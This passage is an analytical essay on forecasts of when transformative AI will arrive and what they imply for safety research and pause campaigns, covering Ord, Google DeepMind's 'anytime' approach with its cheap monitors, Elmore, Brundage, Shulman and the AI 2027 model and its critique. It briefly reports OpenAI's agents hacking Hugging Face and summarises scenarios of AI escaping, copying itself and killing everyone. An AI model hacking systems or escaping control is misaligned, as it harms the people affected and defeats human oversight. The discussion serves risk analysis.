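Taylor and MacAskill deliberately leave out how likely each scenario is, and including it makes the forecast important again. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, the threshold stays at 1.3 to 1.5 points. If 2035 is four times as likely, a researcher must be able to achieve about 5 to 6 points in 2027 to justify working on the early scenario. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by roughly this much, since moving from a 50 percent chance of early arrival to a 20 percent chance changes the odds fourfold. Their disagreement about the date therefore changes the threshold much more than Taylor and MacAskill's estimate of the value of the future does.

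### Ord's case for preparing for both

Toby Ord thinks that arguing over whose date is right is the wrong approach for most people. In his Forethought essay, he argues that anyone with a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree see things more clearly. These people come from different fields and draw on different evidence, and no one person is in a good position to judge all of it. Many of them are also unsure themselves. The leading estimates that Epoch AI, a research group, collected in 2023 all had 80 percent intervals at least 50 years wide.

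Expert opinion has also been unstable. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recalls researching an episode on why experts had shifted to later dates during 2025. As he was finishing it, opinion swung back toward earlier dates. Yet an index that combines 40 AI benchmarks had been rising at a fairly constant rate since September 2024. If opinion can reverse while progress is steady, a planner shouldn't rely entirely on current expert opinion.

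Ord's argument is weaker for someone who has examined the evidence closely and still disagrees with other experts. One reader of the Forethought essay gave a 25 percent chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50 percent within five, and said that deferring to other experts barely changed these estimates. The reader also thought that work aimed at early arrival had more leverage, because researchers can prepare for a world they already know and because the risk is higher if AI arrives early.

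Ord agrees that early arrival deserves extra attention, since the world would be less prepared for it. Governments, universities and civil society should hedge by giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify. The right amount depends on leverage. In the model of a divided field, a 20 percent chance of early arrival justifies 20 percent of the effort if leverage is equal, but 43 percent with Levin's multiplier of 3. But Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

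Researchers who prepare for late arrival also have to prepare for a different world. Nine years ago, there were no large language models. By 2035, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Ord therefore recommends putting less work into measures tailored to today's companies and politicians, and being more open to approaches that would not work now.

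Ord also thinks that his colleagues underrate slow projects, which can grow far beyond what their founders could have done alone. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

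Slow research might still have value if transformative AI arrives early. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems could take over unfinished work. People could direct those systems to continue even a very incomplete research program, and so rely less on an AI's own judgment about what to study. One critic replied that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because theory takes time away from work on current systems.

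The two-project example treated the slow project as worthless if AI came early. If it instead keeps a tenth of its value, the urgent project becomes better when the chance of early arrival exceeds 39.5 percent, only slightly above the original 37.5 percent. If it keeps half, that threshold rises to 50 percent. So Nesov's argument changes the choice only if AI systems can make good use of much of the unfinished work.

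Some evidence from early 2026 suggests that this will be difficult at first. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes trying to automate small safety projects. AI systems could do straightforward work that would take a person from a day to a few weeks, but their poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. They did best when they could easily check their results, which is rarely possible in theoretical research. But a half-finished theory might supply some of the judgment they lacked.

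### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind has chosen a research plan that needs only a rough forecast. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will be developed but find 2030 plausible. They therefore aim for an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures the company could put in place quickly if needed. This favors measures that fit how developers already train and run AI. For instance, AI systems can help people judge the work of more capable systems, and a monitor that uses little compute can pass the most suspicious outputs on for a closer check. Shah and colleagues accept that such measures are imperfect. Other approaches might offer firmer guarantees but might not be ready in time.

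This plan only requires early arrival to be plausible. It hardly matters whether the chance of powerful AI by 2030 is 20 or 50 percent, because the company would want measures it could use at short notice either way. The plan also follows the 2022 suggestion that researchers should shorten Wentworth's 18-month gap, since a company that needs less time to deploy its best idea can spend longer looking for a better one.

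But the approach depends on what kind of AI arrives. Shah and colleagues assume that developers will continue to improve AI by applying more computing power, more data and better algorithms to learning and search. If this progress stalls, much of their research will become less relevant, but the danger will also recede. If a different method of building AI takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink their strategy from the start. They looked for evidence of continued progress only as far as 2030, since the main inputs are hard to estimate beyond that. The chance that a different method takes over grows with every year that AGI fails to arrive, so the anytime approach is better suited to early arrival than to late.

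That is a reasonable division of labor for one company. Only Google DeepMind can install safety measures in its own models, while people elsewhere can study ideas for systems that do not yet exist. If every research group copied the company, the field would have little ready if an unfamiliar kind of AI arrived late. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it presumes that the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they do.

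### Whether a broad distribution says anything

Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will arrive stretches from next year into the next century. Ord imagines explaining it to a smart policymaker, who concludes that forecasters have no idea when AI will arrive. Ord thinks this is a much better summary than a single year, though it undersells the information in the distribution.

Judging by the model of a divided field, a broad forecast is much more useful than ignorance. Someone with no idea when transformative AI will arrive might think it equally likely to come in each of the next 100 years, which gives a 3 percent chance of arrival within three years. Averaging Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities gives about 35 percent. If 35 percent is right, a field that planned for 3 percent would do as badly as if it had lost 45 percent of its researchers.

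Settling the dispute between the two experts would add much less. A field that planned for 35 percent would waste about 5 percent of its effort if Erdil's 20 percent was right, and about the same if the right figure was 50 percent. It should therefore assign at most about one researcher in twenty to finding out which expert is closer. Nobody can provide a perfect forecast, but one would be worth nearly as much as doubling the field, because everyone could work on the case that was going to happen.

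A broad distribution can still be a poor guide. Ord's gives transformative AI about a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years. A field that planned for 10 percent when 35 percent was right would waste about 20 percent of its effort. Ord's milestone is more demanding than the automation of AI research, so 10 and 35 percent could both be right, but a research group still has to decide which milestone its work must come before. People can follow Ord's advice to keep an open mind about the date and still disagree about the next three years, which matter most for how they divide their work.

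Better estimates for those years may come more from measuring current progress than from elaborate forecasting. After METR reported how fast Anthropic was progressing, Lifland and colleagues put that estimate into their detailed model and got a median of February 2027 for AI that outperforms the best human research teams. A much simpler straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027.

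## A campaign for a pause, and policy work that would be the same whatever the date

Some researchers can prepare for transformative AI arriving early while others prepare for it arriving late, but a political campaign usually asks for one thing. If that thing is equally worthwhile whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040, the campaigners can ignore the forecasts. Holly Elmore, who organizes protests against AI companies, and Miles Brundage, who was working for an AI company at the time, have both argued that this is usually true of AI policy.

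### The case for setting forecasts aside

Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that people worried about AI risk have known for at least two years that a catastrophe is too likely and too close. She says they should therefore stop refining their forecasts and work on solutions. She proposes an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, a goal PauseAI US pursues through protests and lobbying. She says this demand has not depended on the exact state of AI since GPT-4, so it still makes sense if AI improves faster than anyone expected.

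She considers any other plan too fragile if small changes in the forecast would change it, and thinks its supporters should find a sturdier one. In her view, people who rethink their strategy every time a company releases a better model should have allowed for better models from the start. She suspects that many people discuss dates because it feels like a game with a right answer, and points out that they hardly ever express their forecasts as opportunities to act. She makes an exception for careful forecasts that guide someone's own work or help persuade outsiders.

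In decision-theory terms, Elmore is claiming that a pause is a robust action, so a forecast is worth nothing to someone who can work toward a pause. Michael Dickens, commenting on her post, argued for preferring such actions because nobody will ever be very confident about how AI will go, so a plan has to work even if the forecast behind it is wrong. He thinks slowing AI down, ideally through an international treaty, works in more possible futures than anything else.

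Brundage, then at OpenAI, had reached a similar view in 2022. He still valued timeline research far above a random research topic, but thought it had passed the point of diminishing returns. Part of its purpose had been to show that AGI was reasonable to plan for, and by 2022 it had done so. Surveys showed that AI researchers considered AGI plausible this century, a co-author of the leading AI textbook had written a book that took it seriously, and government reports mentioned it without dismissing it. Brundage doubted that slightly better surveys would persuade anyone who was still unconvinced, and governments often act without a consensus anyway.

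He also thought that most of the necessary policies were the same for any reasonable date. AI companies needed better ways to assess risks and coordinate with each other, governments needed to start on serious regulation, and both needed competent, well-intentioned staff. After about a decade in AI policy, he could think of few cases where more confidence about the date would have helped much.

His best evidence is a forecast that came true. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew what OpenAI and other developers were working on. This did not help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system's abilities and risks once it existed, coordinate with other organizations, and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. His objection therefore differs from the usual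 one, that forecasts are inaccurate. But the forecast covered only two years, and OpenAI was already committed to working on AI, so the example is weaker evidence about people who have yet to choose a job, an audience or a method.

### What still depends on the date

Trevor Levin agreed with Elmore that people plan too much around a median, but replied to her post with several choices that do depend on timing. If the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, everyone, including PauseAI, needs a political strategy suited to it. If those decisions are many years away, the people who make them may not remember what anyone said in 2025, which makes public communication less useful than it would otherwise be, compared with research or training. Technical safety research also depends on how closely today's models resemble the ones that will matter.

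Another commenter applied the point about administrations to people who specialize in influencing one party. Suppose a specialist can build contacts in only one party, and those contacts help only if that party holds the presidency when transformative AI arrives. Republicans hold it until January 2029. Suppose also that each party has an even chance of holding it at any later date.

| Chance of arrival before 2029 | Republican president at arrival | Democratic president at arrival | Advantage needed to choose Democrats |
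| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (roughly Ord's estimate) | 55% | 45% | 1.2 times as effective |
| 28% (Kokotajlo's, earlier in 2026) | 64% | 36% | 1.8 times |
| 50% (a little below Kokotajlo's in November) | 75% | 25% | 3 times |

These estimates refer to somewhat different milestones, but they show how much the choice can vary with the forecast. A specialist who would be one and a half times as effective among Democrats should work with them under Ord's forecast, but with Republicans under either of Kokotajlo's. Choosing by Ord's forecast when Kokotajlo's earlier one was right would lose about 16 percent of the expected benefit, and the reverse mistake would lose about 19 percent. The specialist could still ask either party for the same law.

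A policy's content can therefore stay the same whatever the date, even when the date affects its timing, its audience and the order of the steps toward it. David Manheim, who shares Elmore's view that people discuss timelines too much, made a similar distinction. He wrote that if the world faces 90 percent unemployment or a threat to its existence, it needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven, although the politics may be very different.

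Forecasts also affect how Elmore's supporters want to campaign. Some think that protests and in-person organizing take too long, and that PauseAI should just try to go viral on social media. She replies that the protests attract online attention even while they are small. She may be right about the method, but their disagreement is partly about how much time is left, even though they all want the same pause.

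A commenter who was not working on a pause thought timelines would be highly relevant to anyone who was. Campaigners need to guess how soon warning incidents will come, because that determines what to prepare and how fast to use their money and people. If progress is slow enough, the public may get used to each new danger and never react.

### How Brundage's reasons have held up

Brundage's claim that forecasts had already had most of their persuasive effect was true mainly of people who followed AI closely. Levin observed in 2025 that most people, including most of those whose actions might matter most, did not expect very powerful AI within the decade. Forecasts backed by evidence had already drawn attention to AGI from people in governments. Benjamin Todd said he wrote about short timelines for outsiders who had never heard the arguments.

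Elmore accepted that not everyone knew enough, but she thought forecasts were a poor way to inform them. In her view, a forecast causes panic and leads people to quibble over the date, without telling them what to do. She preferred to persuade the public that AI is dangerous, and expected elites to be more receptive once that view was popular. In October 2026, a similar campaign reached well beyond people who study AI risk. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes a nationwide protest calling for a freeze on rapid AI development. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Women's March, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The organizers mainly argue that the people should determine the future of AI instead of technology executives, which doesn't depend on when transformative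 AI will arrive.

Events in 2026 also support Brundage's doubts about persuading people with more surveys. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes this as the key incident that ended the optimism among researchers and made a pause or slowdown seem likely. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. People like Pachocki already expected powerful AI soon, and his concern was how far safety work had fallen behind.

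The best support for Brundage's view of policy content comes from people with very different forecasts. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) is a joint article by two groups. One expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The other, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expected AI to bring gradual economic growth, as earlier technologies had. Both groups say governments should require AI developers to be transparent, arrange independent audits and build up their own ability to track AI. They also say nobody should let AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring.

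A pause is not on that list. The shared measures have fairly small downsides if AI progress turns out to be slow, whereas a pause would delay all the benefits of better AI, so people who disagree about the date can agree on audits more easily than on a pause. Brundage's argument is therefore stronger for the kind of policies he listed than for the pause Elmore wants.

Brundage's claim about his own experience looks weaker since December 2024, when he published *Time's Up for AI Policy*. He had left OpenAI by then, and the company had just announced o3, a model unusually good at mathematics and programming. Brundage wrote that within the next few years, developers would almost certainly build and deploy AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain. He argued that anyone who could help govern it should do so immediately or within months, instead of preparing to have an impact several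 years later. He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025.

He had already recommended many of the policies in 2022, including regulation, better safety practices at companies and more expertise in government. But his view of the date had changed the schedule and the kind of research he thought worth doing. He now thought there was no time for thousands more papers on immediate steps such as security, and that people should limit fundamental thinking about policy to the later stages of AI, once superhuman systems exist. For someone choosing between a government job and a doctorate, this advice is very different from his 2022 summary, "just do reasonable stuff".

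### The forecast behind "act now"

People who say that the date doesn't matter usually have a limited range of dates in mind. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* called for the United States to address the risks immediately, whether superintelligence was one year away or ten. Brundage wrote that the right actions do differ between a timeline of one year and one of 100. Elmore's first premise is that the danger is close. Each argument relies on a forecast, although a very rough one is enough.

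The essay *We're not ready* more explicitly bases its case for pausing immediately on a chance of more than 10 percent that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. If that chance were one in a million, the world could use those years to prepare without pausing. The pause would end once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Another pause might follow soon after, and the cycle could continue for decades.

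Elmore suggested that the exact level of risk stops mattering much once the chance of doom is above about 5 percent. Whether someone's estimate is above that level depends on when they expect advanced AI to arrive and how dangerous they think it will be. The expert panel's answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and Kokotajlo's distribution implies more than 75 percent for his own milestone. A person who thinks advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of causing doom once it arrives would estimate the overall risk by 2050 at 8 percent using the panel's forecast and at least 15 percent using Kokotajlo's. Both exceed 5 percent, so this person can ignore the dispute about dates. For a person who puts the danger at 10 percent, the totals are 4 percent and at least 7.5 percent, so whether the risk exceeds 5 percent depends on which forecast they use.

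Elmore's claim that we already know enough is therefore reasonable for people who consider AI very dangerous. Those who are less worried would first need to know the date or be persuaded that AI is more dangerous than they think. Another comment on Elmore's post recommended directly studying questions about the danger, such as whether alignment is easy and whether AI could rapidly improve itself, because assumptions about them also largely determine the forecast date.

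### Whether asking early spoils a later chance

Carl Shulman agrees that AI could cause human extinction but opposed an early pause. He told 80,000 Hours that he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems because he expects a pause to do the most good when AI is close to automating AI research. He expects progress to be extremely fast then and a takeover to be possible, so having six months instead of two for safety work could make an enormous difference. Evidence of spectacular AI abilities would also give governments much more reason to act.

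A voluntary pause before then could make a later one harder. If only the companies most worried about extinction stopped, they would lose ground to the least worried, and if only the United States and its allies stopped, they would lose some of their lead over other countries. The race would then be closer at the most dangerous time, leaving less room to slow down. Shulman would also rather use political capital on other requests, such as giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

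When a commenter raised this argument, Elmore replied that trying to time the request was far too clever. She argued that campaigning early makes a pause sound more acceptable and gives people time to think about it. If an AI system then causes a frightening incident, people will call for a pause only if they have already heard that a pause could prevent such incidents. She expects the campaign to gain political capital over time, as people discuss it, rather than use it up.

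We can use invented figures to see what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a pause now would do 1 unit of good, a pause near the automation of AI research would do 5, and campaigning now has a 10 percent chance of winning a pause now. The expected immediate benefit is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the campaign also lowered the chance of the later pause by two percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which would cancel that benefit. A larger reduction would make the campaign harmful overall, while an increase would add to its benefit. With these figures, a small effect on later opinion matters as much as a 10 percent chance of immediate success.

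The evidence about that effect is poor. Another commenter, Will Aldred, supported Elmore by citing the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote that political influence grows when people use it successfully. Hubinger said that presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to pass more, become more popular and bring long-term gains to their party. But Wake Up To Politics' *The Sandcastle Presidency* reports that the political scientist Jacob Holt found that the more of a president's agenda becomes law, the worse the president's party does in the midterms. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi say in *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success* that research on whether public approval gives presidents influence over policy has been inconsistent. Hubinger's claim is also about successful uses of influence, and a campaign can ask for a pause for years without getting one.

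The argument resumed in mid-2026, when Katja Grace (2026), in *AI pause*, disputed the idea that society has a limited amount of "pausing credit" to save for later. She thinks the main obstacle is that people believe a pause is impossible, so achieving one would make the next much easier and would leave machinery to reuse. One reader offered Covid as a counterexample, because lockdowns seem to have made many people less willing to accept such measures again. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. A third put the chance that an early pause would help a later one at about 50-50. If the possible help and harm are equally large, they cancel out, and the choice depends on whether the early pause would be good in itself. Shulman thinks that depends largely on whether the other great powers join.

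Waiting has its own risks. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a pause will become harder to achieve as AI approaches human level. One of Grace's readers said an agreement might come slowly, because campaigners would have to win support and work out details such as how to track computer chips, governments would have to negotiate and would probably fail the first time, and the final agreement might not take effect for another two years. If all this took four years, campaigners who wanted a pause by the end of 2030 would have to start now.

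Other readers thought a government could act much faster within its own borders, and pointed to the controls the United States had just placed on Anthropic's model Fable. Shapira welcomed these controls in *Why I’m Happy the Government Banned Fable*. But stopping a model's release is easier than stopping its development, and one reader called a pause on public release alone "in many ways worse than useless".

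The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. As one reply to Elmore pointed out, governments are very unlikely to agree to a pause unless public concern about AI rises sharply, and that will probably happen near a critical moment anyway. Campaigning before then mostly prepares people for that moment. Shulman worries about pausing too early, but a campaign that can't yet succeed doesn't run that risk, though it could still annoy possible allies. An organizer of a July 2026 march on AI companies says that after an earlier protest, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. This is only weak evidence that protests help, but it gives no sign that asking early made Anthropic less willing.

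A forecast matters much more to someone who accepts Shulman's argument than to someone who accepts Elmore's. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a pause now would come close to the time Shulman considers best, so his argument supports asking for one immediately. If Erdil's median of 2040 is more accurate, Shulman's argument still favors waiting. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes that governments slow AI development as soon as possible, so that the amount of progress made in 2025 would take 5 to 10 years. Nobody would then have to choose the right moment for a pause.

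### Cases that might change Brundage's mind

In 2022, Brundage listed three kinds of evidence that would make him value timeline research more. One was several cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of it, in ways that the existing evidence for AGI this century could not have justified. At least two cases may now qualify. The prospect of early AGI helped persuade 80,000 Hours to change its strategy in 2025 and Coefficient Giving to expand its AI grants in 2026, and the plausibility of AGI this century could not alone have justified their haste. But both organizations could also see AI improving quickly, so it is hard to know how much the forecasting contributed. Brundage also changed his own schedule in 2024, but he based that on the progress of AI models and what he knew of the companies' work, and did not mention a timeline study.

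He also wanted realistic examples in which different dates, within a reasonable range, lead to substantially different policies. Shulman's argument provides one, since it implies that a pause is better now if AI research will soon be automated and better later if it won't. Other examples mix the date with disagreements about what AI will do. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supports a plan for slowing AI, concedes that the plan hardly matters if the 2040s will bring only a few clever innovations. A reader recalled that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend different preparations for a world of slow progress. But they also expect AI to have milder effects, so their advice might stay the same even if they moved their dates earlier.

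The remaining possibility was that timeline research would be a good stepping stone to other valuable work. The strongest case for this is Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. After publishing *AI 2027*, the group wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. Lawfare calls the method "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. The group had practiced this on a forecast before applying it to a treaty. It might have written Plan A without spending years on dates, but Brundage had asked only that the stepping stone be useful, even if it wasn't necessary.

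## AI 2027: a dated scenario written to be acted on

Before turning to treaties, Kokotajlo's group wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes Kokotajlo writing the sequence on a whiteboard: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of the year, and then superintelligence. China merges its AI companies and plans to steal OpenBrain's models. In one of the story's two endings the race continues and AI kills everyone, and in the other a slowdown prevents this.

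*AI 2027* presented its scenario as a best guess, and said that it aimed to be accurate and was not recommending anything. It was also meant to start a broad conversation about how to steer toward a better future, and it offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. Its value therefore depends partly on what other people do with it.

### Which year the authors meant

When the group began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The authors still considered 2027 the most likely single year. In his Forethought essay, Ord says that AI 2027 was by then an illustrative early scenario, which is also fair, since the authors put more than half of their probability on later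 years. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 also peaks before its median, with the peak in 2028 and the median in 2030.

The scenario as a whole was much less likely to come true than its date. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, but then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the particular goals that the AI develops perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. If the year had a 25 percent chance and the goals 15 percent, and the two were independent, the chance of both coming true would be about 4 percent.

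Few readers noticed the difference between a most likely year and a median. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining it at the top of the page. Two months later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project accused them of implying that the group had been confident about 2027, and of comparing its old most likely year with its new medians. The group admitted that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently. It wrote to each publication, and according to the comments under the post, only one replied, denying any mistake.

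These are the medians for AGI that the two men have given:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024, drafting begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

So the newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they exaggerated the shift. Within three months the forecasts were moving earlier again, and by November the group thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from about 2070 in 2018 to between 2027 and 2030 by November 2020, and has stayed in that range since.

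### How the model produced its dates

Lifland and Nikola Jurković modeled when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of their two methods extends the trend METR measured in the length of tasks AI can complete. An AI has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed it would at first double every 4.5 months. Jurković thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need 10 years.

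Each forecaster gave about 40 percent probability to steady doubling and another 40 percent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is

*t* = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

*t* stays below 45 months however large *n* becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. If a year has 2,000 working hours, reaching Jurković's threshold from 15 minutes takes about 10 doublings, and reaching Lifland's takes about 16.

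| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Steady doubling | Superexponential curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurković) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differed by a factor of 80. This difference moves the date by more than two years if doubling is steady, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. The model then moves all these dates earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research, and adds a few months for the coder to become cheap.

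The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts from the predicted date when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds estimates of how long AI will take to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as handling larger and more complicated software. The central estimates for those obstacles add up to about two years.

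### What titotal found wrong with it

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) in June. titotal mainly objects to the superexponential curve, which reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on how capable AI is now. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The 10 percent figure affected the results more than almost any other input, but the AI 2027 team allowed no uncertainty about it and gave little reason for choosing it.

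The model added the speedup from AI research to every curve, so even the "exponential" option was not really exponential. titotal ran the speedup equation backward and found it implied that AI had made research more than 50 percent faster since 2022, while Jurković's own estimate was 3 to 30 percent.

The second method depended on judgment more than its presentation suggested. The published curve was fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by hand. The AI 2027 team had also shared a graph of past and future progress that their model had not produced.

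METR's data contained only 11 points, which is too few to choose between curves with several adjustable parameters. To demonstrate this, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend using the same data:

| Assumption | Superhuman coder by Jurković's threshold | By Lifland's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurković's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
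| The fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty, promised to correct the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They maintained that, despite the faults, superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. A revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but the chance of superhuman coders by 2027 was still 25 to 40 percent. They called theirs the least bad timeline model available and challenged others to build a better one. Another response, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the detailed work but argued that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

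The objection about the curve has held up well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, the group says that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend is and the answer can change the date enormously. It now relies most on how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speedup factor minus one grows exponentially, then

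months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(final speedup − 1) / (current speedup − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speedup of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and a date of spring 2028. Changing the current speedup to 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, would move the date to September 2027. Changing it to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would move it to 2030. This range is narrower than the one from titotal's six curves, but it comes from varying only one input, and the formula depends on progress not levelling off.

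Kokotajlo was struck that the model gave almost the same date whether he set it using programmer speedups, company revenue or time horizons. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he chose the inputs in all three cases. The update admits that the authors may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their views.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal objected most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", which titotal had seen happen with *AI 2027*. The critique recommends making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoiding anything that could go badly wrong if the forecast is mistaken.

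Defenders of the scenario reply that someone who ignores it and stays in the same job is also relying on a forecast, usually an unstated one in which the next ten years resemble the last ten. Unlike the scenario's forecast, that one has no code that others can inspect. Defenders add that most of the choices people have made because of short timelines, such as saving less for a few years or leaving college to work for a safety nonprofit, would do no lasting damage if AI came late.

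The reply is correct, but it is only a reason to use some model, and it supports any other explicit forecast equally well, including METR's simple trend. Under that trend, a superhuman coder would arrive between 2031 and 2035, soon enough to justify a modest hedge. Only people who would plan differently for 2027 than for the early 2030s needed the more elaborate model.

How far such a person had to trust it depends on the decision. At the top of its range, the revised model gives a 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. If a slower rival model gives 5 percent, a person who puts weight *w* on the first model and the rest on the second should estimate the chance as 0.05 + 0.35*w*. In the two-project example, the urgent project becomes better above 37.5 percent, so this person would have to give the *AI 2027* model at least 93 percent of the weight to prefer that project.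 For a precaution that is worthwhile above 10 percent, 15 percent of the weight would be enough.

titotal is right to warn against making major sacrifices that depend on one early date, but the defenders are right that small precautions are worth taking. Waiting for a model that would satisfy a physicist is itself a bet that AI will come late. Avoiding bets that could go badly wrong also requires a rough idea of the odds, which titotal declined to give.

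One comment on titotal's critique probably gives the best account of the model's role. On this view, the AI 2027 team already had general reasons to expect powerful AI soon and used the modeling to check whether a 2027 story would break sharply with known trends, while the main evidence was that people with good forecasting records found the story plausible. But Lifland says the modeling was a significant part of why Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028.

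### How the story compares with 2026

Readers can check a dated scenario against what happens, and Kokotajlo had already benefited from this. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a rougher scenario that ran to 2026. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted chip export controls, $100 million training runs and AI systems that reason step by step.

*AI 2027* has also done fairly well so far:

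| In the story | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2026: AI automates much routine coding | Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February, nine months after release |
| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months behind on one index, which may understate the gap |
| Mid-2026: China begins to nationalize its AI research | No sign of it |
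| Mid-2026: the leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | The group doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against their own AI agents |
| By January 2027: AI has at least doubled the pace of algorithmic progress | In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI |
| January 2027: AI might be able to escape, hack into servers and copy itself | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which is part of that ability |

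The scenario looked too early in January but now looks roughly on schedule. In April, the group estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the story, and in August it estimated 70 to 90 percent. If progress continued at 75 percent of the story's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. In November, the model's median date for AI that outperforms the best human research teams was February 2027, slightly earlier than the story's date for a superhuman researcher.

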